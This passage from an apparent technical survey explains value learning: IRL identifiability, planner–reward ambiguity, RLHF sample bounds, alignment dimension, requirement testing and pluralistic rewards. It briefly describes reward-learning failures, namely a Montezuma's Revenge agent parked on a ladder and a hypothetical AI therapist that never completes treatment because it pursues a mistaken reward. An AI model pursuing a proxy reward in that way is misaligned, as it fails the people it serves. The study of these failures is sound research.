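A change of circumstances can therefore provide the missing information. Suppose a second person has the same x and y but gives tomorrow a weight of only 0.5, and runs on 82% of mornings. Then x + 0.5y = 1.5. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 0.4y = 0.4, so x and y are both 1. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two noisily rational agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether a particular set of agents is enough. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if researchers can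 design the environments themselves, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as any number could.

These results require the observer to know the discount factors. If we wrongly think the second runner's is 0.7, we get y = 2 and x = 0.1, which fits both people's behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a small simulation with two experts. For every pair of discount factors tested, some reward function reproduced the experts' behaviour, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. Comparing two people also assumes that they want the same things, which is often false. Watching one person in several environments avoids that assumption, but that person's wants can change over time.

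### Means mistaken for ends

The runner's x and y illustrate a distinction that matters for safety, between running as an end in itself and running only as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied what happens when a system confuses the two. They distinguish a state's reward, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to.

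The main example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds at each step only with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

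Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step at each goal. It earns 99 per 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns 105 per 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

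The instrumental goal leads straight to the terminal goal, so its value is almost as high. A learned reward that mixes in a little value will therefore overrate it. Apart from scale and an added constant, Marklund and colleagues write the learned reward as

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value, and β is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to trap the agent, and in general the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. Their theorem states that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The terminal reward is large but the agent can rarely collect it, whereas it can collect the small mistaken reward at every step. In the harmless ambiguity described earlier, the agent had to pay its bonus back on leaving a state. Here it never has to.

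Marklund and colleagues also show how this confusion can arise when a system learns rewards from people's comparisons. The standard method assumes that people judge a short episode only by the rewards within it, but people often also consider where it leads. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value up to a constant. In the three-state example, this again produces the worst outcome. The error comes from the method's wrong assumption about what people are judging, not from mistakes in their comparisons, so more data only increases confidence in the wrong reward.

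Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its learned reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, so it keeps setting one-minute exercises and never completes the treatment. They acknowledge that their first theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

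### Planners and rewards

The discussion so far has assumed that people are at least noisily rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

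Suppose a café customer can have tea or coffee and orders tea. If we ignore ties, the customer prefers one drink or the other, and there are four possible planners.

| Planner | Order if the customer prefers tea | Order if the customer prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | tea | coffee |
| Anti-rational | coffee | tea |
| Always tea | tea | tea |
| Always coffee | coffee | coffee |

Four of the eight combinations result in an order for tea. The customer prefers tea in two of them and coffee in the other two, so the order alone is no evidence about which drink they prefer. If we allow ties, the "always tea" customer may have no preference and simply be following a rule.

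Watching the customer in other cafés doesn't help. For any planner p, there is a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). A person with planner −p and reward −R therefore behaves exactly like a person with planner p and reward R in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

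An assistant acting for the customer may therefore serve the wrong drink whether it chooses tea or coffee. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is half the loss from serving the wrong drink, whichever drink the customer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

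### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

Nobody thinks people are anti-rational, and an obvious objection to the idea is that it is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this objection by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function pair as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Applying the planner to the reward in the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour gives that behaviour, and a short extra instruction turns the behaviour into a degenerate pair. For example, the planner could ignore all rewards and copy the behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere. Or the planner could maximise immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else. In any reasonable programming language, these degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Similarly, reversing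 both the planner and the reward changes the length very little. The result for the copying planner also holds if we count running time as well as length, since copying the behaviour takes hardly any longer than producing it.

However, this doesn't prove that simplicity favours the wrong pair. Under the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more likely. If people's behaviour comes from pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for that behaviour might compute the goals and the imperfect pursuit of them. The degenerate pairs would then need the same program plus an extra instruction. Physics allows a similar construction, in which the universe starts out empty and obeys one "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This description is at most slightly longer than the simplest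 one, but physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a second claim, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the simplest. They argue that the reasonable pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them, so behaviour alone can't determine which choices are rational. They present this second claim as a conjecture, and their arguments for it are weaker than their proof. The reasonable pair is certainly complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the claim requires the pair to be more complicated than the shortest program for that behaviour.

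The conjecture is still plausible, because we have little reason to expect a brain to have one part that stores wants and another that plans how to satisfy them. The shortest description of a person's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward. Somebody would then have to decide which parts to count as wants and which as mistakes. Simplicity may well rule out the most perverse pairs of planner and reward, but it is unlikely to separate wants from mistakes exactly where people would.

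### More realistic models of error

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner. Assuming noisy rationality, for example, always yields a definite reward function once we fix the remaining constants. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour that gives every action some probability has a noisily rational explanation. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the person is noisily rational, and if they aren't, the inferred reward may not be theirs. Data from a second environment can expose the problem, because there may be no reward function that fits both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption by studying people who are still learning, so their behaviour changes over time.

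Adding human errors to the model makes it more realistic, but the same behavior can then fit more than one set of values. Suppose both runners give tomorrow less weight than they think it deserves, by a factor b. The log-odds of running are now x + bγy, and the two observations give x = 1 and b·y = 1. The next-day benefit y is therefore worth 1 if b is 1, but 2 if b is 0.5. Adding runners with the same bias but other discount factors can't separate b from y, since the two always appear multiplied together. The model without b gives a single answer, but that answer is wrong if the bias exists.

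If we assume people are strictly rational, we have to conclude that someone who keeps forgetting to take their medicine doesn't care much about their health. We can avoid this conclusion by allowing for forgetfulness, but then the same behaviour fits many different levels of concern. In the café, if we allow only the rational planner, ordering tea means preferring tea. Each planner we add can only enlarge the set of preferences that fit.

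We can sometimes measure the bias with other kinds of data. If the runners also decide today whether to run next week, b reduces the weight of both the run and its benefit, so we can calculate b from how often they say yes. But a person may plan to run next week and then stay in bed. We still have to decide whether the plan or the morning's choice better reflects what they value, and we can't determine that from their choices alone.

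### Statements and normative assumptions

People also say what they value and admit to mistakes. If someone says "I wish I ran more", we have a reason to think that they value the plan and that the morning in bed was a lapse. But speaking is behaviour too, so the reversed pair predicts the same words from someone who wants the opposite. Statements help only if we assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. This assumption is mostly reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people say about their values.

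One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head could tell which explanation was right, if they knew what its variables stood for.

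Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough, and that any method also needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that the purpose of attributing preferences to people in this way is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better.

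Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) state their assumptions openly in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a list of the values relevant to a task and assume that an agent adds them up with fixed weights. Their method then learns from demonstrations and comparisons what each value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested it in simulations of firefighting and of choosing routes through a road network. These assumptions make the problem much easier, but the method can't discover a value that isn't on the list.

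A system that only has to predict people's value judgements can learn them directly, so it doesn't need to solve this problem. Language models learn from text in which people explain their choices, regret them and criticise each other's, so they may learn to separate wants from mistakes much as people do. Designers who want an AI system to act on those judgements still have to decide whose judgements to use, and when to trust them over what people do.

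## How many human judgements are needed

Developers can learn what people value by asking them to judge an AI system's outputs, instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Typically, people see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers fit a reward function to these judgements and then train the system to produce responses with high rewards, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each judgement takes somebody's time, so it matters how quickly the number needed grows with the complexity of what people value.

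### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most of these methods use a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the noisy rationality of the previous section, applied to two options. People choose the first response half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3. The developers use maximum likelihood estimation to find the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

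The noise in people's answers helps reveal how much better one response is than another. If people always chose the better response, their answers would reveal only the order of the responses. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, discuss the related problem that when some reward fits every recorded answer perfectly, the best-fitting rewards are infinite.

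If each response had its own unrelated reward, judgements about old responses would tell us nothing about new ones. Researchers therefore often describe each response by d numerical features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers in its last internal layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that with n comparisons the error in the estimated weights is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

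C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where C doesn't depend on n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. With δ = 0.05, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 77, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially.

The formula assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. It counts only the judgements needed to weight features that earlier training supplied. If no feature distinguishes a sincere apology from a manipulative one, no number of comparisons will teach the system to value them differently.

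### Which questions people answer

Zhu and colleagues measure error over the kinds of pairs that people compared, so a small error guarantees little about other responses. Suppose people have compared responses A and B thousands of times, but have compared C only once, with B, and C happened to win. The best fit gives C the highest reward allowed, and a system that picks the response with the highest estimated reward will pick C. If C's true reward is 1 lower than B's, this happens 27% of the time, however often people compare A with B.

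Zhu and colleagues prove that on some problems this way of choosing loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every n above 1. They propose pessimism instead, which ranks responses by a cautious lower estimate of their reward. The loss then shrinks at the same rate as the error in the weights, if the comparisons adequately cover the good responses.

An example adapted from Li and Xu shows how the choice of questions affects the result. Suppose a response earns a reward of h for being honest and k for being kind. Comparing a response that is both with one that is neither gives information about h + k. Comparing an honest but unkind response with a kind but dishonest one gives information about h − k. Together the two questions determine h and k, even though nobody compares a response from one question with a response from the other.

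Li and Xu prove that, ignoring constants, no method can guarantee a worst squared error below μd/N over the questions asked. N is the number of answers, and μ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the questions cover the features. In the two-question example, d is 2. If 1,000 answers are split equally between the questions, μ is 1 and the limit is 0.002. If 999 answers go to one question and one to the other, μ is 500 and the limit is 1. More answers to the first question alone would not lower that limit.

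### A finite list of candidate rewards

A weighted sum is one way to restrict the rewards a learner considers. Another is to list them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume that every response is either acceptable or unacceptable and that the true reward function is one of |R| candidates. Each training example is a prompt with one acceptable response. After m examples, their learner's rate of unacceptable responses is at most of order

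ln|R| / m

This has the same form as the finite-class bound, so even a very long list of candidates need not require many examples.

The learner has to use the examples in the right way, though. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail even with two candidates. Suppose one candidate accepts only "no" for every prompt, while the other accepts both "yes" and "no". The first is correct, so every example has the answer "no". A model that answers "no" to every training prompt and "yes" to all others fits the data perfectly. The second candidate accepts all its answers, so maximum likelihood may select it, even though it is wrong on every new prompt. A learner that always answered "no" would have been right under both candidates without seeing any data.

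### The alignment dimension

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) extends the question to infinite classes of rewards. An existing model generates k candidate responses to each prompt, and the learner has to pick an acceptable one. For almost every prompt, the existing model produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ. The learner trains on m prompts, each with k responses labelled as acceptable or not. With probability at least 1−δ, it must learn a rule that picks an acceptable response at least a fraction 1−ε of the time. This is like PAC learning, except that several answers may be right and the learner needs only one.

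Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a class of rewards using pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. With d pairs, there are 2^d ways to choose a winner in every pair. The class shatters these pairs if, for each of the 2^d choices, it contains a reward that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. A learner who knows the winners of some shattered pairs can therefore infer nothing about the winners of the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. Their main theorem states that a class is learnable in this set-up exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

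For example, suppose every response has a known score, and the reward treats a response as acceptable if its score is above an unknown threshold. If two responses score 3 and 7, the 7 may be the only acceptable one, but the 3 never can be. The dimension is therefore 0. The learner needs no training data because it can pick the candidate with the highest score, which is acceptable if any candidate is.

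Now suppose that the reward accepts the scores in an unknown interval, perhaps because a reply can be too blunt or too gentle. The interval from 2 to 4 accepts only the 3, and the interval from 6 to 8 accepts only the 7, so the dimension is at least 1. Shattering two pairs would involve four different scores and four ways to choose the winners, each needing an interval that accepts both winners and neither loser. The two winners would have to be neighbours when the four scores are put in order, but four scores have only three pairs of neighbours. No class of intervals can therefore shatter two pairs, and the dimension is exactly 1.

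The dimension stays at 0 even if the threshold varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. The learner then can't infer the threshold for a new prompt from any finite training set, so it can't tell which responses are acceptable, but the candidate with the highest score is still a safe choice. Hanneke and colleagues use a class like this to show that an obvious method can fail. The method learns a yes-or-no reward from the training data, then picks a candidate that this reward accepts. If the candidates always fall just above and just below the threshold, any such reward is wrong about nearly half of them. A graded reward would work in this example, but it's an open question whether learning one first works in general. Pessimism isn't a general solution, because in some learnable classes no candidate is acceptable under every reward that fits the data.

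Their own method learns a rule for picking the acceptable response from a pair. To train the rule, it draws two random responses to each training prompt and keeps the pair if exactly one is acceptable. On a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and picks the candidate with the most wins. Suppose that 5 of 53 candidates are acceptable, and that the rule is right whenever it compares an acceptable candidate with an unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate then wins at least 48 comparisons and each unacceptable one wins at most 47, so the method picks an acceptable candidate.

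The tournament needs at least one acceptable candidate. The chance that all k are unacceptable is at most (1−γ)^k, which is no more than e^(−γk), so it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives k = 47 candidates. The full guarantee must also allow for errors in the comparisons, so Hanneke and colleagues divide the permitted error equally between the two kinds of failure, which raises k to 53.

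The number of training prompts is then of order k²d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The k² arises because 53 candidates form 1,378 pairs, and a mistake in any of them could spoil the tournament. For a class of dimension 1, k²/ε is about 280,000, before multiplying by the logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. The number needed may be much smaller, since the paper's best lower bound is only of order d/k².

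These guarantees rest on strong assumptions: every response is either acceptable or unacceptable, the true reward belongs to the class, and the labels are never wrong. In practice, people usually compare two responses, and their answers are noisy. The theory doesn't yet cover comparisons based on graded rewards.

The assumption about γ is also demanding, because it applies to unusual prompts as well as ordinary ones. If the existing model handles some strange moral dilemmas acceptably only once in a thousand attempts, k rises from 47 to 4,606. The theorem also does not limit the computation required. A class of 2^1000 rewards based on a cipher has an alignment dimension of at most 1,000, since shattering d pairs requires 2^d different rewards. The class is therefore learnable in the theorem's sense, although no feasible algorithm could learn it if the cipher is good.

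### Testing a model on new requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents the intended behaviour as a large collection of separate requirements, or proxies, rather than using a single reward function for everything people want, as this report has done so far. Each proxy consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations, and the highest acceptable average loss.

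Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use self-driving cars as an example. A system trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. Two separate proxies could instead limit imitation error in ordinary traffic and collisions in dangerous situations. Once the system meets the imitation limit, imitating drivers more closely can't make up for collisions.

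In the Aligned-PAC learning framework, the designer draws requirements at random from some distribution and trains the system on them. The system is aligned to the extent that it also meets other requirements from the same distribution. Alignment is therefore treated as generalisation, with whole requirements in place of the examples used in ordinary learning.

Suppose that a developer has finished training a model and wants to test it. Losses and limits lie between 0 and 1. The model's score on a requirement is 0 if its average loss is within the limit, and otherwise the square of the excess. The "mis-alignment gap" is its average score over all possible requirements minus its average score over those used in training. Theorem 1 shows how to estimate this gap to within ε with probability at least 1−δ. The developer draws

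N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements, rounded up, and tests the model on 1/ε fresh examples of each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. The developer then makes an equally large test of the training requirements, again with fresh examples, for a total of 70,120.

An accuracy of 0.1 is coarser than it sounds, because the scores are squares. A model that exceeded the limit by 0.3 on every new requirement would have an average score of only 0.09. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that needs fewer examples. It tests most requirements on very few examples and uses a smaller number of thorough tests to correct the resulting bias. The total number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can do better in general, apart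 from constant factors. The number of new requirements still has to grow as 1/ε².

Theorem 4 describes a pass-or-fail test that needs fewer examples. The developer wants to rule out models whose average loss exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of requirements. The test uses 600 new requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total, and a model passes only if its average loss on the sampled examples is within the limit for every requirement. A model that the developer wants to rule out has at most a 5% chance of passing.

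A good model may also fail. Suppose each example has a loss of 0 or 1, and for every requirement the model's true average loss is 0.5 and the limit is 0.6. With 35 examples per requirement, the model has about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit by chance on each one, so it is almost certain to fail at least one of 600 tests. By a standard bound, 470 examples per requirement would give it at least a 95% chance of passing all 600, but would raise the total to 282,000 examples.

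### Training on many requirements

Minimising the average loss over all the training requirements could leave some of them badly violated. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a method called proxy-boosting, which starts by giving every training requirement the same weight and then repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Test it on fresh examples of every requirement.
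3. Increase the relative weight of the requirements on which it did worst.

The final system consists of all the models produced along the way and picks one of them at random each time it is used.

The method works if two assumptions hold. There must be a single model that meets practically every requirement with some margin to spare. And for any weights, the first step must find a model whose weighted loss is close to the lowest possible, with a shortfall smaller than that margin. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call whatever procedure does this a learning oracle. Let ρ be the margin minus the shortfall. With n training requirements,

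32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds are then enough for the combined system to meet all of them, with probability at least 1−δ.

For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 24,355 rounds, and each round produces another trained model. This would be too expensive for a large language model, although fewer rounds might be enough in practice. The guarantee applies only to the average over the models, so an individual model may violate a requirement badly.

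The learning oracle is the more serious assumption because finding a nearly optimal model may be infeasible, as with noisy parity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that they assume this difficulty away. They show that a developer who can reliably solve ordinary training problems can also meet many requirements at once.

The theorem also doesn't show that the system will meet requirements it wasn't trained on. The main question left open is how many training requirements that would take. The 3,506 and 600 requirements calculated above are for testing an already fixed model. Learning is harder to analyse because training searches through an enormous number of possible models, and some of them may meet the training requirements by chance. For the same reason, a developer who uses test results to improve the model needs new requirements for the next test.

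For a finite class of models, one can get an answer by applying the finite-class bound with whole requirements as the examples, assuming the developer can measure each average loss exactly. But for large networks this bound is far too high to be useful, as it is with ordinary examples. Networks may generalise across requirements much better than the bound suggests, but no theory yet predicts this.

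All these guarantees also hold only for the distribution the requirements are drawn from. Somebody has to write the requirements or build a system that generates them, and thousands of slight variations on the same few concerns would leave other concerns untested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. If neither detects a certain kind of harm, the model could pass every test and still cause it.

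### Whether values have to be low-dimensional

These bounds grow with the number of features, so one might conclude that people's values are learnable only if they depend on few features. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online forum post, makes this argument. It proposes that evolution channelled human motivation through a few simple signals, and that alignment is possible only because of this compression. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a good sign, because compression that loses information would produce it.

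The post relies on a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. To learn to perform nearly as well as an expert, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

demonstrations. Here k is the number of features that the reward depends on, ε is the permitted loss in performance, and γ is now a discount factor, which determines how far ahead the expert plans. The table gives the results for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

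| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that we are doomed if learning complex values takes 20 billion demonstrations, but that the problem may be solvable if values are simple enough to cut that number by a factor of about 200.

However, the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one, so the result might be large only because the formula is loose. Much of the 21 billion also comes from the planning horizon. Shortening it from 100 steps to 10 reduces the number a hundredfold without making the values any simpler. The number also grows only slightly faster than in proportion to k. A thousand features make learning harder, but the formula does not imply that learning becomes impossible at any number of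 features.

The post also cites evidence that preferences have a simple structure inside language models. In one experiment, four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. But a commenter objects that a single direction for "good" inside a model is not a short description of goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but you couldn't explain elephants with one number to an alien who had never heard of them. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network already represents what elephants are.

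Another commenter replies that the whole description must at least fit inside the model, which may take up only 8 gigabytes. That is true, but 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, for which the finite-class bound gives over 400 billion examples at 90% accuracy. The size limit is therefore too high to show that values are easy to learn.

Another objection in the comments is that simple signals need not produce simple values. Even if evolution gave people a simple reward system, their values also depend on a lifetime of experience. Similarly, a network trained with a simple loss function can learn something very complicated from complicated data.

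The number of features therefore depends on what the learner already represents as well as on the values themselves. A learner that already has good concepts of honesty, consent and harm might need only a few thousand comparisons to learn how people weigh them, while a learner without those concepts would have to acquire them first. The post suggests increasing the number of comparisons to see where predictions stop improving. According to the post, this should happen at around 150 comparisons if there are about ten dimensions. The experiment would show how much a particular model still has to learn, but not how complicated human values are.

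### When people disagree

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in three datasets of human comparisons, an average of 63%, 74% and 84% of the people who judged a pair chose the more popular response. The lowest possible figure is 50%, so 63% represents a lot of disagreement.

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, it scores that response 0.85 higher. The same split would arise if everyone were slightly unsure, or if 70% firmly preferred the first response and 30% the second. If the data don't record who gave which answer, even unlimited comparisons can't fully determine the mix of opinions.

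Sometimes no single reward function fits people's preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts a 50% split on every pair, and more data won't correct this prediction.

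Halpern and colleagues instead look for a collection of reward functions whose "votes" match the proportions of people on each side. In this example, three equally weighted rewards match them exactly. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε rewards are always enough to bring the average squared error in the proportions down to ε. Finding a perfect match is NP-hard, even when the exact proportions are known, so they use a heuristic that adds one reward at a time.

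A larger collection of rewards needs more data. If one reward needs d dimensions, Halpern and colleagues' bound for k rewards grows roughly in proportion to kd ln(kd). With 1,000 features, eight rewards require about ten times as many comparisons as one. To guarantee an error within 0.1, the bound requires roughly 2.6 billion comparisons, yet in their experiments a few rewards did well on new prompts after training on thousands of pairs. Two to four rewards matched the proportions better than any single reward that always picks the majority's choice could. But this is a fairly weak standard, because a single Bradley–Terry reward can predict percentages and would be harder to beat.

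The number of people who judge each pair also matters. If 70% of the population prefers the first response and four people vote, the observed proportion has an expected squared error of about 0.05. Using more pairs doesn't reduce the error in each label, but this error raises the expected error of every collection by the same amount, so it doesn't change which collection is best.

If people fall into a few groups with similar preferences, the method in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) can sort them into those groups and then fit a Bradley–Terry model to each. With ten equal groups, each model gets a tenth of the comparisons, so its error is about three times as large. Halpern and colleagues doubt that such groups are stable, since people's preferences depend on context and people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply.

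One way to reduce the number of judgements needed is to assume that people share an understanding of each value and differ only in how important they think it is. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one shared reward for each value and a set of weights for each group. If there are 1,000 features, five values and 50 groups, a separate reward for each group would require estimating 50,000 numbers. Shared rewards would require 5,000 for the values and 200 for the groups' weights, since each group's five weights must add up to 1. That is almost 90% fewer, but the method depends on a near-consensus about what each value means. People who agree that fairness matters often disagree about what is fair, and the method would average over that disagreement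 because it can't represent it.

Disagreement also affects the guarantees that don't use Bradley–Terry. Hanneke and colleagues' assumption that labels are never wrong fails when two people label the same response differently. Proxy-boosting needs a single model that meets every requirement, and no such model exists if one group forbids what another requires. A designer could replace the conflicting requirements with one about the disagreement itself, such as a limit on the share of people who object to a response. A model might be able to meet that requirement, but the designer would have chosen the limit.

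## Learning values faster with human-like similarity judgements

The number of judgements a learner needs depends partly on which features it already has. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* by giving the same learner different judgements of which actions are similar and measuring how quickly and safely it learned people's value judgements. They imagine a robot assistant that gets a mild penalty for stealing candy. Its owner would want it to infer that it shouldn't do worse things of the same kind, without having to try them. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

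### Similarity and generalisation

Wynn and colleagues represent a learner's similarity judgements as a table with a score for each pair of actions. They measure representational alignment as the Spearman correlation between a table from people and one from a model. This correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the pairs have the same order from least to most similar in both tables, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

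The actions in the experiment include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride, and paying for a cup of coffee. Most people would presumably find stealing and refusing to pay the most alike. A model that compares wording might instead pair refusing to pay with paying for coffee. If a learner were penalized for refusing to pay the taxi driver, the human similarity judgements would lead it to predict a penalty for stealing too, while the word-based ones would lead it to predict a penalty for buying coffee.

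Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, makes this exact. It treats the values of all the actions as normally distributed quantities that vary together. The similarity of two actions serves as their covariance, which determines how much the value of one says about the value of the other. The prediction for a new action is a weighted sum of the known values, and the weights depend only on the similarities. For two known actions that are equally similar to the new one, the prediction is

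ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (v + s)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known values, c is the covariance between the new action and each known one, s is the covariance between the two known actions, and v is the variance of each.

Suppose that both known values are 1, v is 1 and s is 0.5. If c is 0.8, the prediction is 1.6/1.5, or 1.07. If c is 0.4, the prediction is 0.53. Two learners with the same data and method can therefore reach quite different conclusions about an action that neither has tried. The prediction of 1.07 is higher than either known value because the method starts from a prediction of 0 and two partly independent pieces of evidence both raise it.

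A mistake about s affects the prediction less. If the learner has the correct c of 0.8 but overestimates s by 0.4, at 0.9, the prediction is 0.84. Wynn and colleagues conclude that similarities between old and new actions matter more than similarities among the old ones. But their formula measures how far a learner departs from what a person's similarities would predict, not from the truth. Human similarity judgements help only if actions that people find alike also tend to get similar value judgements.

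### Fifty actions and ten kinds of value

Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from a dataset about justice. They asked 200 people to rate how similar pairs of actions were, and collected more than 20 ratings per pair. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 for one of ten qualities: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, popularity, social status, enjoyability or difficulty. The learner had to discover each action's score, which was the average of 20 people's ratings.

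During the learning phase, the learner could use only 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it picked one of ten randomly selected actions from this set and received that action's score with a little noise added. It used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option from the learner's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with uncertain values sometimes get high draws, so the learner explores, but it explores less as the uncertainty shrinks. A choice counted as bad if its score was below 50. After this phase, the learner had to choose among the other 25 actions without learning further.

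The similarity table stayed fixed, and the learner could change only its value estimates. Any consistent difference in results between tables therefore comes from the inductive bias they supply.

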